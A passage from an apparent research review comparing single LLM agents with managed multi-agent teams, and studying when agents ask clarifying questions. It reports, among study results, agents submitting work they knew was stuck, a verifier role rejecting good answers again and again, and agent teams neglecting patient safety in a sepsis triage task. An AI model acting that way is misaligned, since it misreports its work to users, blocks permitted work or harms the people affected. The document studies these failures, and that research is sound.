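It isn't clear how closely the compute was matched. Kim and colleagues say in one place that they matched the number of steps and in another that they matched reasoning tokens. Their listed settings allow a single agent 10 steps and three workers up to 45 between them (three steps each in five rounds). If the teams did get more compute, their losses look worse and their gain on financial analysis looks less impressive. The runs were also short, at about 7 turns for a single agent and 28 for a managed team, so they can't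 show how either would perform over a day of work.

### What gets lost between agents

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) controlled the budget more directly. They capped the number of *thinking tokens*, the text a model writes while reasoning towards an answer, and split the same cap among the members of each team. The tasks were questions that require several linked facts, such as where the director of a particular film was born.

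The experiment covered four models and five team designs. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, the single agent answered 41.8% of questions correctly on average, and the best team design, a debate, answered 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, three team designs scored 42.0% to 42.3%, close to the single agent's 42.6%. The design most like a managed team, in which a planner splits the question into ordered steps for workers, scored only 38.7%. Teams had a clear advantage only at 100 tokens, which is too few for a team or a single agent to reason usefully.

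A system can use less than its capped budget, and Google's reports of thinking tokens are approximate. But the teams generally used more tokens than the single agents, so extra thinking doesn't explain the single agents' lead.

Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory, the *data-processing inequality*. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that team members pass on. The team writes its messages from C, so M = g(C) for some process g. The theorem then gives

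I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; X) is the amount that knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Rewriting a text can lose information about the answer but can't add any.

The same holds for error rates. Whatever method a team uses to answer from M, an agent with C could write the same messages itself and apply that method, and it would then make errors equally often. It might also have a better method available. The lowest error rate achievable from C is therefore no higher than the lowest from M.

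This argument assumes that the single agent makes ideal use of everything in its context window. A real model may effectively use only a degraded version of C, written C̃. The theorem doesn't guarantee that I(Y; C̃) ≥ I(Y; M), so a worker with a good brief could do better than an agent that reads a long record badly. The experiments on fading instructions suggest this is a real possibility in long runs.

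The argument also requires every message to come from C, but a worker that runs a test or opens a new file can learn something that was never in C. And because the theorem is about the best possible reader, a team with more compute might still beat a real agent.

Tran and Kiela tested the effect of degraded context by damaging the text given to one model, Qwen3-30B. The single agent did better than the planned team when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the team did clearly better at 70%. Masking tokens had a similar effect, but the single agent stayed ahead when they deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences on similar topics. Adding irrelevant sentences is probably the closest match to a long record of ordinary work, so these results are only weak evidence that a team helps an agent cope with such a record.

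Tran and Kiela also looked at how the planned teams went wrong. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the team got wrong, and the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. In the 124 questions the team missed, it considered almost twice as many people, places and other entities, and Tran and Kiela describe it as drifting away from the question's constraints. In 23 of those 124, the team found the right answer while reasoning but left it out of the final reply. The same broad search helped in the 72 cases where the single agent explored too little.

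### A manager that improved results

Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026), in *GVS5H*, found large gains from adding a manager. Their system uses the same model in every role and starts each call with a fresh context window. The calls share a folder containing the problem, a plan, notes and the current solution. The work proceeds as follows:

1. The manager writes a short strategy and three to six tasks.
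2. A worker writes down the main difficulty, possible approaches and likely pitfalls, but no solution.
3. The manager merges these ideas into the task list, then either declares the problem solved or chooses the next task.
4. A new worker does that task, rewrites the solution and the notes, and suggests what remains to be done.
5. The harness runs the solution on the problem's public tests, where it can. If a test fails, the work continues even if the manager has declared the problem solved.

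Steps 3 to 5 repeat up to ten times. The loop also stops if the manager assigns the same task twice in a row. If it ends without the manager's approval, a final worker writes the solution.

Gao and colleagues tested this on 100 hard programming-contest problems, with five runs per model. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, went from 66.8% in a single call to 92.4% with the manager. Four other models gained between 3.6 and 10.8 points. Claude Fable 5 scored 90.4% in a single call, and Gao and colleagues didn't test it with a manager because of the cost.

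On average, the models produced about three times as much output with a manager, but adding a manager could still be cheaper than using a stronger model. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with a manager scored 93.0% and cost $5.76 per 100 problems, while calling Fable 5 once per problem cost $61.11 in total. The difference between their scores was not statistically significant.

Gao and colleagues attribute the gains to splitting up the problem and keeping the results in files. The system records the key idea before writing code, so the next call doesn't have to work it out again. Each call also has a limited job, which makes it less likely to run on without finishing. In a single call on one problem, Qwen3.8-27B found the right approach but used all 250,000 available tokens checking special cases and never wrote a program. With the manager, it put the same approach in the plan and a worker implemented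 it, succeeding in all five runs. Gao and colleagues chose their examples from problems where the manager succeeded and the single call failed, so the examples can't show how often each mechanism mattered.

Some of the gain came from avoiding cut-off answers. Without a manager, Qwen3.8-27B returned no code in 35 of 500 attempts, often because it had reached its output limit. The managed version solved 28 of those 35, which accounts for 5.6 of the 25.6 points gained. Raising the single call's limit from 128,000 to 250,000 tokens added only 3.2 points, so a higher limit alone didn't match the gain from adding a manager.

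The managed version also had other advantages. Only the managed version received test results, which were available for 73 of the 100 problems. It was compared with a single call to the model, not an agent that could work in a loop. A single agent with the same folder and tests might have improved just as much. Another useful comparison would be to make three separate attempts and use the public tests to choose among them, at roughly the same cost. Gao and colleagues tried neither, and they say they didn't attempt an equal-token comparison.

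The test results can't explain every gain, though. An earlier version of the system that didn't use test results raised Claude Opus 5 from 88% to 95% and Qwen3.6-35B from 26% to 44%, but left Kimi K3 at 86%. Each figure comes from a single run. Contest problems are short and precisely specified, so these results don't show whether a manager would preserve the loan-records rule through days of work.

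### Task, model and budget

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different tasks, models and budgets. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared six team designs with a single agent, all using GPT-4.1 and the same limits on steps, though not on tokens. On 3,302 tasks from ten benchmarks, the single agent scored 76.7%. EvoAgent, which generates and revises its agents' prompts, scored 79.7% with 27% more tokens. The other five scored 1.7 to 8.8 points below the single agent, and one of them, ChatEval, used more than four times as many tokens.

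Whether a managed team does better than a single agent seems to depend heavily on the structure of the task. Jarvis, in which a controller plans tasks and assigns them to other agents, scored only 69.3% on those ten benchmarks, which mostly contain self-contained questions and short programs. But it did best of the six designs on GAIA, the benchmark of web and file questions used to test Magentic-One, with 46.7% against 37.6% for the single agent. This resembles the result on financial analysis, where the workers could also gather information separately.

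The booking site is harder to divide among agents than financial analysis but easier than Minecraft crafting. Different workers can build the login and calendar pages, but both pages depend on the database. These results suggest having one agent settle the database design before the others start.

A model that can already organize its own work has less to gain from a manager. In Gao and colleagues' tests, Kimi K3 gained 31.6 points with reasoning turned off and nothing with it on. In Kim and colleagues' tests of newer models on web research, the best team for each model scored between 48% and 50%. The gain over the model working alone was 3 points for GPT-5.2, which was the strongest alone, and 14 points for each of two Gemini 3 models.

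A model can also be too weak to manage a team well. When Fu and colleagues repeated GAIA with Qwen3-32B, all six teams did worse than the single agent. Jarvis, which had previously ranked first, scored 26.1%, against 30.9% for the single agent. In one of Gao and colleagues' settings, Qwen3.6-35B scored 8 points lower with a manager. On one problem, it identified a good approach while planning, rejected it as too error-prone, and chose a slower one that a worker then implemented incorrectly. Managers may therefore help most when a model can solve the parts of a task but has trouble organizing them, but none of the studies varied these two abilities separately.

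If only the manager or the workers can have the stronger model, it may be better to give it to the workers. In Kim and colleagues' web research tests, teams with stronger workers scored 2 to 5 percentage points higher than teams with a stronger manager in all three model families. These differences are small for a test of 100 tasks.

Differences in token budget explain much of the apparent conflict between Gao and colleagues and Tran and Kiela. Gao and colleagues showed that a managed system that produces three times as much output can beat a single call. Tran and Kiela showed that, for their questions, dividing a fixed amount of thinking among a team was usually no better than giving it all to one agent. Equal-token tests are the right way to find out whether the organization itself helps. But the volunteer may care more about the price of a working site, and a cheap model with a manager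 could still be her best option.

The harness can matter more than the choice of team. Fu and colleagues also ran GAIA in Claude Code with GPT-4.1, which could create agents as needed. This setup answered 66.7% of the questions and used about a ninth as many tokens as their single agent. This was one run with different software and execution limits, so it doesn't show that creating agents caused the improvement.

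### When a role replaces the project's goal

Almost all of these results are final scores, which can fail to show that an agent stopped following a rule. Kim and colleagues' category for forgotten facts and Tran and Kiela's error analysis provide some evidence about drift, but neither tracks whether agents followed a set of standing instructions.

Unlike a single agent, a team can also drift because one member puts its role ahead of the project. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026; not the group behind the GHOST experiments) give the example of a verifier whose job is to approve only answers that are beyond doubt. The searchers deliver a good answer, but the verifier keeps rejecting it, so the team keeps revising. On the booking site, a reviewer told to look for faults might keep sending back a calendar that already does what the volunteer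 asked. Shen and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

Fu and colleagues measured a related problem in ChatEval, where several agents discuss each answer. They compared the first agent's answer with the team's final answer on 371 school maths problems. The answer changed from right to wrong in 36 cases and from wrong to right in 6.

The earlier calculation of a checking manager's value assumed that the manager never rejects good work. To see how a supervisor performs in practice, Shen and colleagues built a search team with a planner, two searchers, a verifier and a summarizer. They added a supervisor that read what each agent was about to hand over and could let the work through, attach a note or send it back.

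Without the supervisor, the team scored 42.5 out of 100 on how closely its answers matched the reference answers, and a single agent using the same model scored 42.7. An untrained supervisor lowered the team's score by 1.0 point when it intervened on about a quarter of turns, and by 7.1 points when Shen and colleagues made it intervene at every handover. With intervention at every handover, the average number of turns per task rose from 9.2 to 24.1.

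The result changed when Shen and colleagues trained the supervisor with reinforcement learning, rewarding interventions that led to better final answers. The trained supervisor raised the team's score by 5.3 points when it intervened at every handover. So having a manager check more often helps only if its checks are good enough.

The timing of the supervisor's help also mattered. In tests with a single agent, an untrained supervisor raised the average score by about 1.0 point when it wrote a plan beforehand and by 1.8 points when it intervened during the work, but lowered it by about 1.1 points when it checked the finished answer. After training, all three approaches raised the score, and intervening during the work raised it the most, by 6.7 points.

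Shen and colleagues present these gains as corrections of goal drift, but they measured answers and turns, not departures from the goal. They also define drift broadly, to include continuing to search a topic the agent has already covered as well as disobeying an instruction. The supervisor was a newer and stronger model than the agents it supervised, so some of the improvement may have come from better search ideas. All the models they trained or supervised were small, and a stronger manager might need no special training.

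### Good conduct alone and in a team

A model that acts responsibly alone may act differently as part of a team. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested this with five Claude models. Each model worked either as a single agent or as a team of one manager and eight coders, all running that model. The task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set targets of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

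No program could meet both the detection target and the cost target. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient, which was above the cost limit. The finished software therefore showed which target the agents had favoured.

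With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software detected sepsis at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to limit misinformation while attracting views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Good behaviour by a single agent therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour by a team, and a team that behaves well on one task may not do so on another.

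Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each agent sticks to its own part and nobody takes charge of the whole. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete system, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. In the sepsis task, single agents led by 24 points across all models, but by 4 points after the researchers accounted for these three behaviours.

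This is good evidence that the behaviours are linked to the gap, but not proof that they caused it. The model that labelled the transcripts also knew how each run had ended, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

More communication and checking didn't reliably solve the problem. Srinivasan and colleagues tried a group chat and several forms of review, including reviews specifically of the safety of the whole system. In the most reliable fix, the manager both wrote down the system's safety requirements before dividing up the work and put one coder in charge of safety, with permission to edit any file. This brought teams back to about the level of a single agent in the sepsis task. It also worked for most models in the news task, but left a gap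 of 8 points for Opus 4.6.

The two changes seemed to work differently. Having a safety lead made agents more likely to test the full system and fix what they found. The document didn't affect how often they did this, but it seemed to make them more cautious in their own parts of the work.

These experiments come closer to measuring drift than a general test score does, because they show how a team treats a goal it was explicitly given. But the agents had two goals they couldn't both achieve, and a team that missed more sepsis cases usually did better on cost. Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's choice as the standard, so they measured a change in priorities more than disobedience.

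The calendar worker's clean-up job could go unnoticed for a similar reason. Besides writing down the volunteer's rules for every worker, the manager could make one worker responsible for checking that the finished site follows them and let it change any file that doesn't. Srinivasan and colleagues tested this arrangement only on safety and ethical goals, so it may work less well for an ordinary rule about keeping records.

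## Experiments on when agents ask and what the answers are worth

A worker can check the finished booking site only against the rules the volunteer has given. She never said how long a member may keep a tool, so an agent has to ask her or guess. Researchers study this choice by removing part of a task's complete instructions and comparing how agents do with and without a way to get the missing part back.

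### How an early guess takes hold

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when a request arrives in pieces. They split 600 complete instructions into small parts, and a language model playing the user revealed at most one part per message. In one maths problem, the user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, and later says how many snowballs he wants, how fast he makes them and how fast they melt. Fifteen models attempted six kinds of task, including code, database queries and summaries, with ten runs per instruction in each setting.

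Models scored 39% lower on average when the user revealed the instruction in parts over a conversation than when they received it all at once. The new wording wasn't the cause, because models kept 95% of their original score when all the parts arrived together as a bulleted list. They also had several chances to answer, since each conversation continued until the model gave a correct answer or the user had nothing left to reveal.

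The models' best runs were only 16% worse than before, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models could often still do the task, but their results depended heavily on how the conversation went. Laban and Hayashi found that models tended to offer a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep relying on that first attempt after they received new facts. Two reasoning models did no better than the others. They wrote longer replies, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

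On the booking site, an agent might guess a thirty-day loan period and build the calendar around it before the volunteer mentions she wants seven days. If the site still enforces thirty days after she has said so, the error counts as drift, because the agent now has the instruction.

Repeating the earlier facts helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59% when the facts arrived one by one and 65% when every message also restated the previous ones, compared with 93% when it got the complete instruction at once. A final message that restated everything raised the score to 77%, but in a real conversation nobody knows in advance which message will be the last.

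Later work suggests that the models have the ability to do these tasks but don't use it. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a mismatch between what users mean and what models take them to mean. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to respond to a request given in pieces as they would to the complete request, and those models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. The paper reports that in spring 2026 even frontier models still did worse when a request came in pieces.

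### Removing one piece of a long task

In those conversations the user volunteered every fact, so the model never had to ask. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, built longer tasks in which the agent gets the missing information only by asking for it. They removed four types of information, which on the booking site might be:

- **goal**: whether the site is for members or for staff;
- **constraint**: the maximum loan period;
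- **input**: which file lists the library's tools;
- **context**: what the library means by an "active" member.

A language model chooses what to remove by scoring each piece of information for criticality (how badly the task would go with a wrong value) and guessability (how easily an agent could work the value out). Each piece's priority for removal is criticality × (1 − guessability). A loan period that nobody could guess scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. The name of the tool file might score 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, because the agent could find it by listing the folder.

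Pu and colleagues then ran agents on the shortened tasks to see whether the missing piece mattered. They called a task *outcome-critical* if every attempt failed without that piece, and *benign* if agents reliably worked out what was missing. Running the agents is a better test than asking a model whether a request looks ambiguous, since many ambiguous requests cause no trouble.

The final set has 285 tasks from three benchmarks. A model passed a task if at least one of its three attempts succeeded. These are the average pass rates across models:

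| Benchmark | Complete instructions | Information missing, no questions | Information missing, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (using outside tools) | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 91% | 73% | 79% |

The benefit of asking also depended on what type of information was missing. On MCP-Atlas, models passed 31% to 49% of tasks when a goal, constraint or input was missing, and being able to ask added 23 to 45 points. When context was missing, they still passed 75% to 92%, and asking made little consistent difference, though there were few such tasks.

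A vague instruction may be worse than none. Pu and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash on office tasks and found a pass rate of 29.6% when they deleted a detail and 19.2% when they replaced it with a vague phrase. They suggest that an agent may notice when a detail is missing but be too confident about what a vague phrase means. If so, writing "a reasonable loan period" could cause the volunteer more trouble than not mentioning a loan period.

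Models that asked more often gained more on some tasks but not on others. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, and both gained 32 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and its score rose from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet asked in 11% and stayed at 79%.

Pu and colleagues also told Sonnet in one condition that the user was sitting beside it, waiting to answer, and in another that the user was a busy executive. It asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. Its gain in partial credit fell from 25.6 to 16.7 points, so it kept about two-thirds of the benefit with fewer than half the questions. This suggests a simple instruction can make an agent skip some of its less useful questions.

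### Scoring needless and missed questions

An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, but nobody would want to work with it. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, therefore score questions in two ways. *Precision* is the share of an agent's questions that target a real gap, and *recall* is the share of the gaps that its questions resolve. The combined score is

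Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions, four of which are relevant. Its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An agent that resolved the same four gaps with four relevant questions out of five would have an Ask-F1 of 80%.

The benchmark has 300 tasks, half software repairs and half database queries. Each task has three to five gaps, which can be missing values, ambiguous requests or contradictions. Many appear only once the agent starts work. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% from the written request alone. An agent that asked all its questions at the start would therefore miss many of the gaps that matter.

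With complete information, the four models passed 86% to 91% of database tasks and 67% to 85% of software tasks, again counting the best of three attempts. When they had to ask for missing information, they passed 5% to 39% of database tasks and 1% to 9% of software tasks. Opus 4.6 had the highest Ask-F1 on database tasks, at 57.5%, but the lowest on software tasks, at 29.9%.

The size of this drop is partly due to the design. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents almost never passed without help, and an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four in only about 14% of attempts, so a model that asks fairly well can still have a low pass rate.

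The precision figures may also be too low. A language model compares each question with a list of registered gaps and answers "irrelevant question" if it finds no match, but a real colleague might find some of those questions useful.

Records of the failed runs suggest that the models had different reasons for not asking. The GPT models usually acted on a wrong belief without noticing that anything was missing. Opus 4.6, however, recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck in 45% of its failures to follow the user's intent, and submitted its work anyway. A prompt to look for gaps might help an agent that doesn't notice them, but an agent that knows it is stuck also needs a reason to stop and ask.

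Training can improve both precision and recall. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant or repeated ones. The trained model asked better questions and passed more tasks. Training on database work also helped with software repairs, and vice versa.

### When an answer arrives too late

Even a good question may come too late to help. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, propose an upper limit on what a late answer is worth:

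V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

Here V(t) is how much an answer arriving at step t raises the chance of success, and C(t) is how far the agent has already committed on the missing point. If an answer would add 40 percentage points at the start, it can add at most 10 once the agent is three-quarters committed.

Gulati and colleagues define C(t) as the share of actions so far that depend on the missing fact. Taken literally, this definition makes C equal 1 if the first action depends on the goal, so an answer straight afterwards would be worthless. The limit makes more sense if C is a share of the whole job. The limit also assumes that the agent can't undo committed work, which is true of a sent email but usually not of code. Gulati and colleagues didn't measure C, so their experiment tests whether timing matters but not whether the formula is right.

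They predicted that answers about goals would lose value quickly, because the goal shapes everything that follows, and that answers about inputs would lose value more slowly. To test this, they stopped the agent from asking questions on 84 of the LHAW tasks and inserted a user message with the missing information 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the run. They based these percentages on the number of actions the same model took with complete instructions. Other runs had complete instructions from the start or never received the missing information. The experiment included more than 6,000 runs.

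The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. A case is one task attempted by one model.

| Missing information | Cases | No answer | Answer at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Complete from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 18 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 28 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
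| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 21 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 24 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 31 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On MCP-Atlas, an early answer about the goal helped almost as much as complete instructions, but an answer 70% of the way through the task didn't help at all. In one example, the user wanted a spreadsheet-friendly file and the agents assumed JSON. An answer at 10% fixed this with no work lost. At 50%, two of the three models had to throw away several actions, and by 90% all three had finished in the wrong format.

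The groups are small, though. The goal scores represent 14, 9, 8, 7 and 7 successes out of 18, so the 50% and 70% marks differ by a single success. The tasks are also short, at 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% mark falls at the first or second action. The practical lesson is to settle the goal before starting, or very soon after.

The evidence that answers about inputs keep their value longer is weaker than the paper suggests. On MCP-Atlas, scores did fall more gradually as these answers came later, but the answers also helped less to begin with. Compared with no answer, one given 30% of the way through the run raised the score by only three points, and one given at 90% lowered it by eight. The slower decline is clearer on SWE-Bench Pro.

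The paper's summary also overstates the harm of late answers. It says that answers about the goal lose nearly all their value after 10% of the run, and that any answer after the midpoint is worse than no answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, answers about the goal still raised the score from 0.46 to 0.81 when given 70% of the way through the run, and answers about constraints raised it from 0.56 to 0.68 when given at 90%. An agent may be able to revise code more easily than it can redo a chain of tool calls.

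Those late scores may somewhat overstate how well late answers work. With complete instructions, models finished some of the software repairs in one action, and for those repairs all five answers, including the late ones, arrived at the first action. Gulati and colleagues also point out that a separate message may stand out more than the same words in a long prompt, which could help explain why some late answers beat complete instructions.

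The other results are less informative about timing. On TheAgentCompany, agents succeeded in at most 29% of cases even with complete instructions, and the timing of answers about the goal made no reliable difference. Across the three benchmarks, Gulati and colleagues found that answers gave a statistically significant benefit only when they supplied goals or constraints whose absence reliably caused failure, and only up to 30% of the way through the run. Late answers did waste work. On TheAgentCompany, the share of earlier actions that didn't appear in a fully informed run rose from zero when the answer came at the 10% mark to 21.7% when it came at the 90% mark.

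In a separate test, three models could ask whenever they liked. Each did 100 sessions of office tasks with information missing:

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the run |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the run |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – |

Gemini never asked, even though the prompt for all three models included a warning that critical information might be missing and an instruction to ask for it. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, but the label is odd because the tasks were incomplete and it asked in about half of them. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Sonnet but succeeded in fewer sessions (3% against 11%), though the two models differ in many other ways.

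These rates depend heavily on the set-up. On the same office benchmark, Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked questions in 87% of its runs, Sonnet in 79% and Gemini in 32%. To find out how often an agent will ask, a developer therefore has to test it in the harness where it will run.

### Which questions help in software work

*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) studied which missing details most reduce an agent's success at repairing software. Removing different kinds of information from 700 bug reports lowered the agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Success was most strongly linked to details of the error, such as the message the program printed when it crashed, followed by information on how to implement the fix, then a description of what the program should do instead. This order is tentative because the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

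To be useful, a question must also be one the user can answer. Someone reporting a bug can usually paste an error message or give their Python version, but probably can't explain the order in which internal components run. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the full bug report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. As models asked more questions, the share that were answerable fell and the success rate levelled off.

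They then trained a small model to ask relevant, answerable questions before a separate agent began the repair. Of 250 bug reports, the agent solved 22.4% with no questions and 41.6% with the full report. It solved 36.8% with the small model's questions, about the same as the 35.6% with GPT-5's. The small model asked an average of 3.0 questions per report, and GPT-5 asked 5.1. The two models differed most in how often they asked about the error, which was the subject of 26% of the small model's questions and 10% of GPT-5's.

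Extra questions can do harm as well as waste time, since each exchange adds text to the record and an unhelpful answer may distract the agent. Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that unanswerable questions lower performance, because a version trained without the reward for answerability solved only 24.4% of tasks. But its share of answerable questions was only slightly lower, at 34% instead of 37%, and GPT-5 nano solved 29.6% with the same share, so something else must have contributed to the drop.

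Requests for whole projects leave much more unspecified than bug reports do. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReqClarifyBench, a benchmark built from 341 games, small apps and websites. Each project starts with a request of about 13 tokens, while the full description contains 193 requirements on average. The model questions a simulated user for up to 20 rounds and then writes a requirements document.

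To see what the questions were worth, Chen and colleagues had OpenAI's Codex build the projects from three different starting points:

| Projects | Short request only | Requirements written without asking | Requirements written after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 0.012 | 0.273 | 0.418 |
| Small apps | 0.451 | 0.543 | 0.943 |
| Websites | 0.271 | 0.384 | 0.659 |

Writing down the requirements helped even when the model had to invent them, perhaps because it made the model settle the details before coding. Asking questions first helped further in all three groups. The user can also correct the written requirements before any agent builds on them, as with a written plan.

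The models whose questions clarified the most requirements per question didn't write the best documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro clarified 1.7 requirements per question, compared with 0.65 for GPT-5.6-Sol. But GPT-5.6-Sol's documents scored 0.73 for agreement with the true requirements, on a scale from −1 to 1, while Gemini's scored 0.36. Gemini may have scored lower partly because it stopped asking after two or three rounds with every kind of user, whereas GPT-5.6-Sol continued for about 14 rounds with vague users. To write a good document, a model also has to combine the answers correctly and guess well about whatever it didn't ask.

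### Weighing a question against its cost

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, judge a question by how much its answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about what the user wants. In their notation, G is the user's goal, x is what the agent knows so far, Q is the question and A is the answer. The expected information gain is

I(G; A | Q, x) = E[H(G | x) − H(G | x, Q, A)]

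where H measures uncertainty and E is the average over the answers the user might give.

Suppose the booking agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the volunteer wants a thirty-day loan period, a 25% chance of fourteen days and a 25% chance of seven. The agent then has 1.5 bits of uncertainty. Asking her for the number would remove all of it. Asking only whether she wants thirty days would remove 1 bit on average, because half the time the agent would still have to choose between fourteen and seven.

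Calculating this over everything a user might want is impractical, so Deng and colleagues approximate it in training. They measure the probability a model assigns to the text of the true goal before and after an exchange, and reward the question by the increase in average log-probability per token. Not asking receives a reward of zero, while a question that only adds distracting text can receive a negative one, so training can favor staying silent.

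They trained a small model this way on customer-service tasks and paired it with five different agents. Average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, and the model asked 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task, and success was 23.0%. In another test, Deng and colleagues forced the questioner to ask more. Success rose from about 15% to over 21% at a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell.

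This reward ignores the user's time and doesn't consider how costly a mistake would be. Pu and colleagues state the more complete rule, that an agent should ask when the expected value of the information exceeds the cost of the interruption, the delay and any lost trust. They leave putting numbers on it to future work. A simple version is

net benefit = chance the guess is wrong × cost of a wrong guess − cost of asking

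Suppose the volunteer would need 40 minutes to correct a wrong loan period and 5 minutes to answer a question. If the agent guesses thirty days, it has a 50% chance of being wrong, so asking saves her 0.5 × 40 − 5 = 15 minutes on average. The agent must also choose among four equally likely colours for the page header. This choice has 2 bits of uncertainty, more than the loan period, but a wrong colour takes only 2 minutes to change. A guess has a 75% chance of being wrong, so asking would take her 5 − 0.75 × 2 = 3.5 minutes more than guessing, on average.

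The colour question becomes worth asking if the agent is already writing to her about the loan period. Adding it might take only another half a minute of her time, which is less than the 1.5 minutes it saves on average. If the agent is already 90% committed to thirty days, the limit from Gulati and colleagues would reduce the value of the loan question from 20 minutes to at most 2, too little to justify interrupting her. The question keeps more of its value if the agent can still change the code easily.

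The chance of being wrong is the hardest number to estimate. An agent that is mistakenly 95% sure of thirty days would calculate that a question saves only 0.05 × 40 = 2 minutes, so it wouldn't ask. The GPT models in HiL-Bench failed similarly, and no rule for weighing the benefits and drawbacks of asking can help an agent that underestimates its chance of being wrong.

### What simulated users leave out

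In all these experiments, a language model or a prepared message stood in for the user. The simulated users had the missing information and replied at once, however many questions the agent asked. Pu and colleagues described the user to the agent as a busy executive, but the answers came just as quickly. Real users would therefore probably see smaller gains from the same questions.

Results from ReqClarifyBench suggest that the value of a question depends on the user who answers it. Chen and colleagues based three simulated user personalities on real conversations between developers and coding agents. On average across six models, 45% of questions to a precise expert clarified at least one requirement, compared with 18% for a vague user and 21% for one who kept changing their mind. The documents' agreement with the true requirements was 0.61 with the expert, 0.43 with the vague user and 0.44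 with the changeable one. Even the two less helpful users always replied and had a complete list of requirements to draw on.

The volunteer may not decide on a loan period until someone asks. She might also be asleep when the question arrives, so the agent would have to wait, work on something else or continue with a guess. None of these experiments tested a team in which a worker's question has to go through the manager.

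## What annotated records of failed runs show

Most of the experiments so far ended in a score. If the booking site fails, the volunteer can't learn from a score whether her agents misread the request, dropped a rule halfway, or finished the site and then broke it. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey by Chen and colleagues, describes pass-or-fail results as less and less informative as tasks get longer, which is why more researchers now study the full record of a run. People or language models read the record and label what went wrong and where.

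The labels are only useful if different readers would choose the same ones. Researchers usually measure this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often two readers agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90% of labels and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.8. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

### Fourteen kinds of failure in teams

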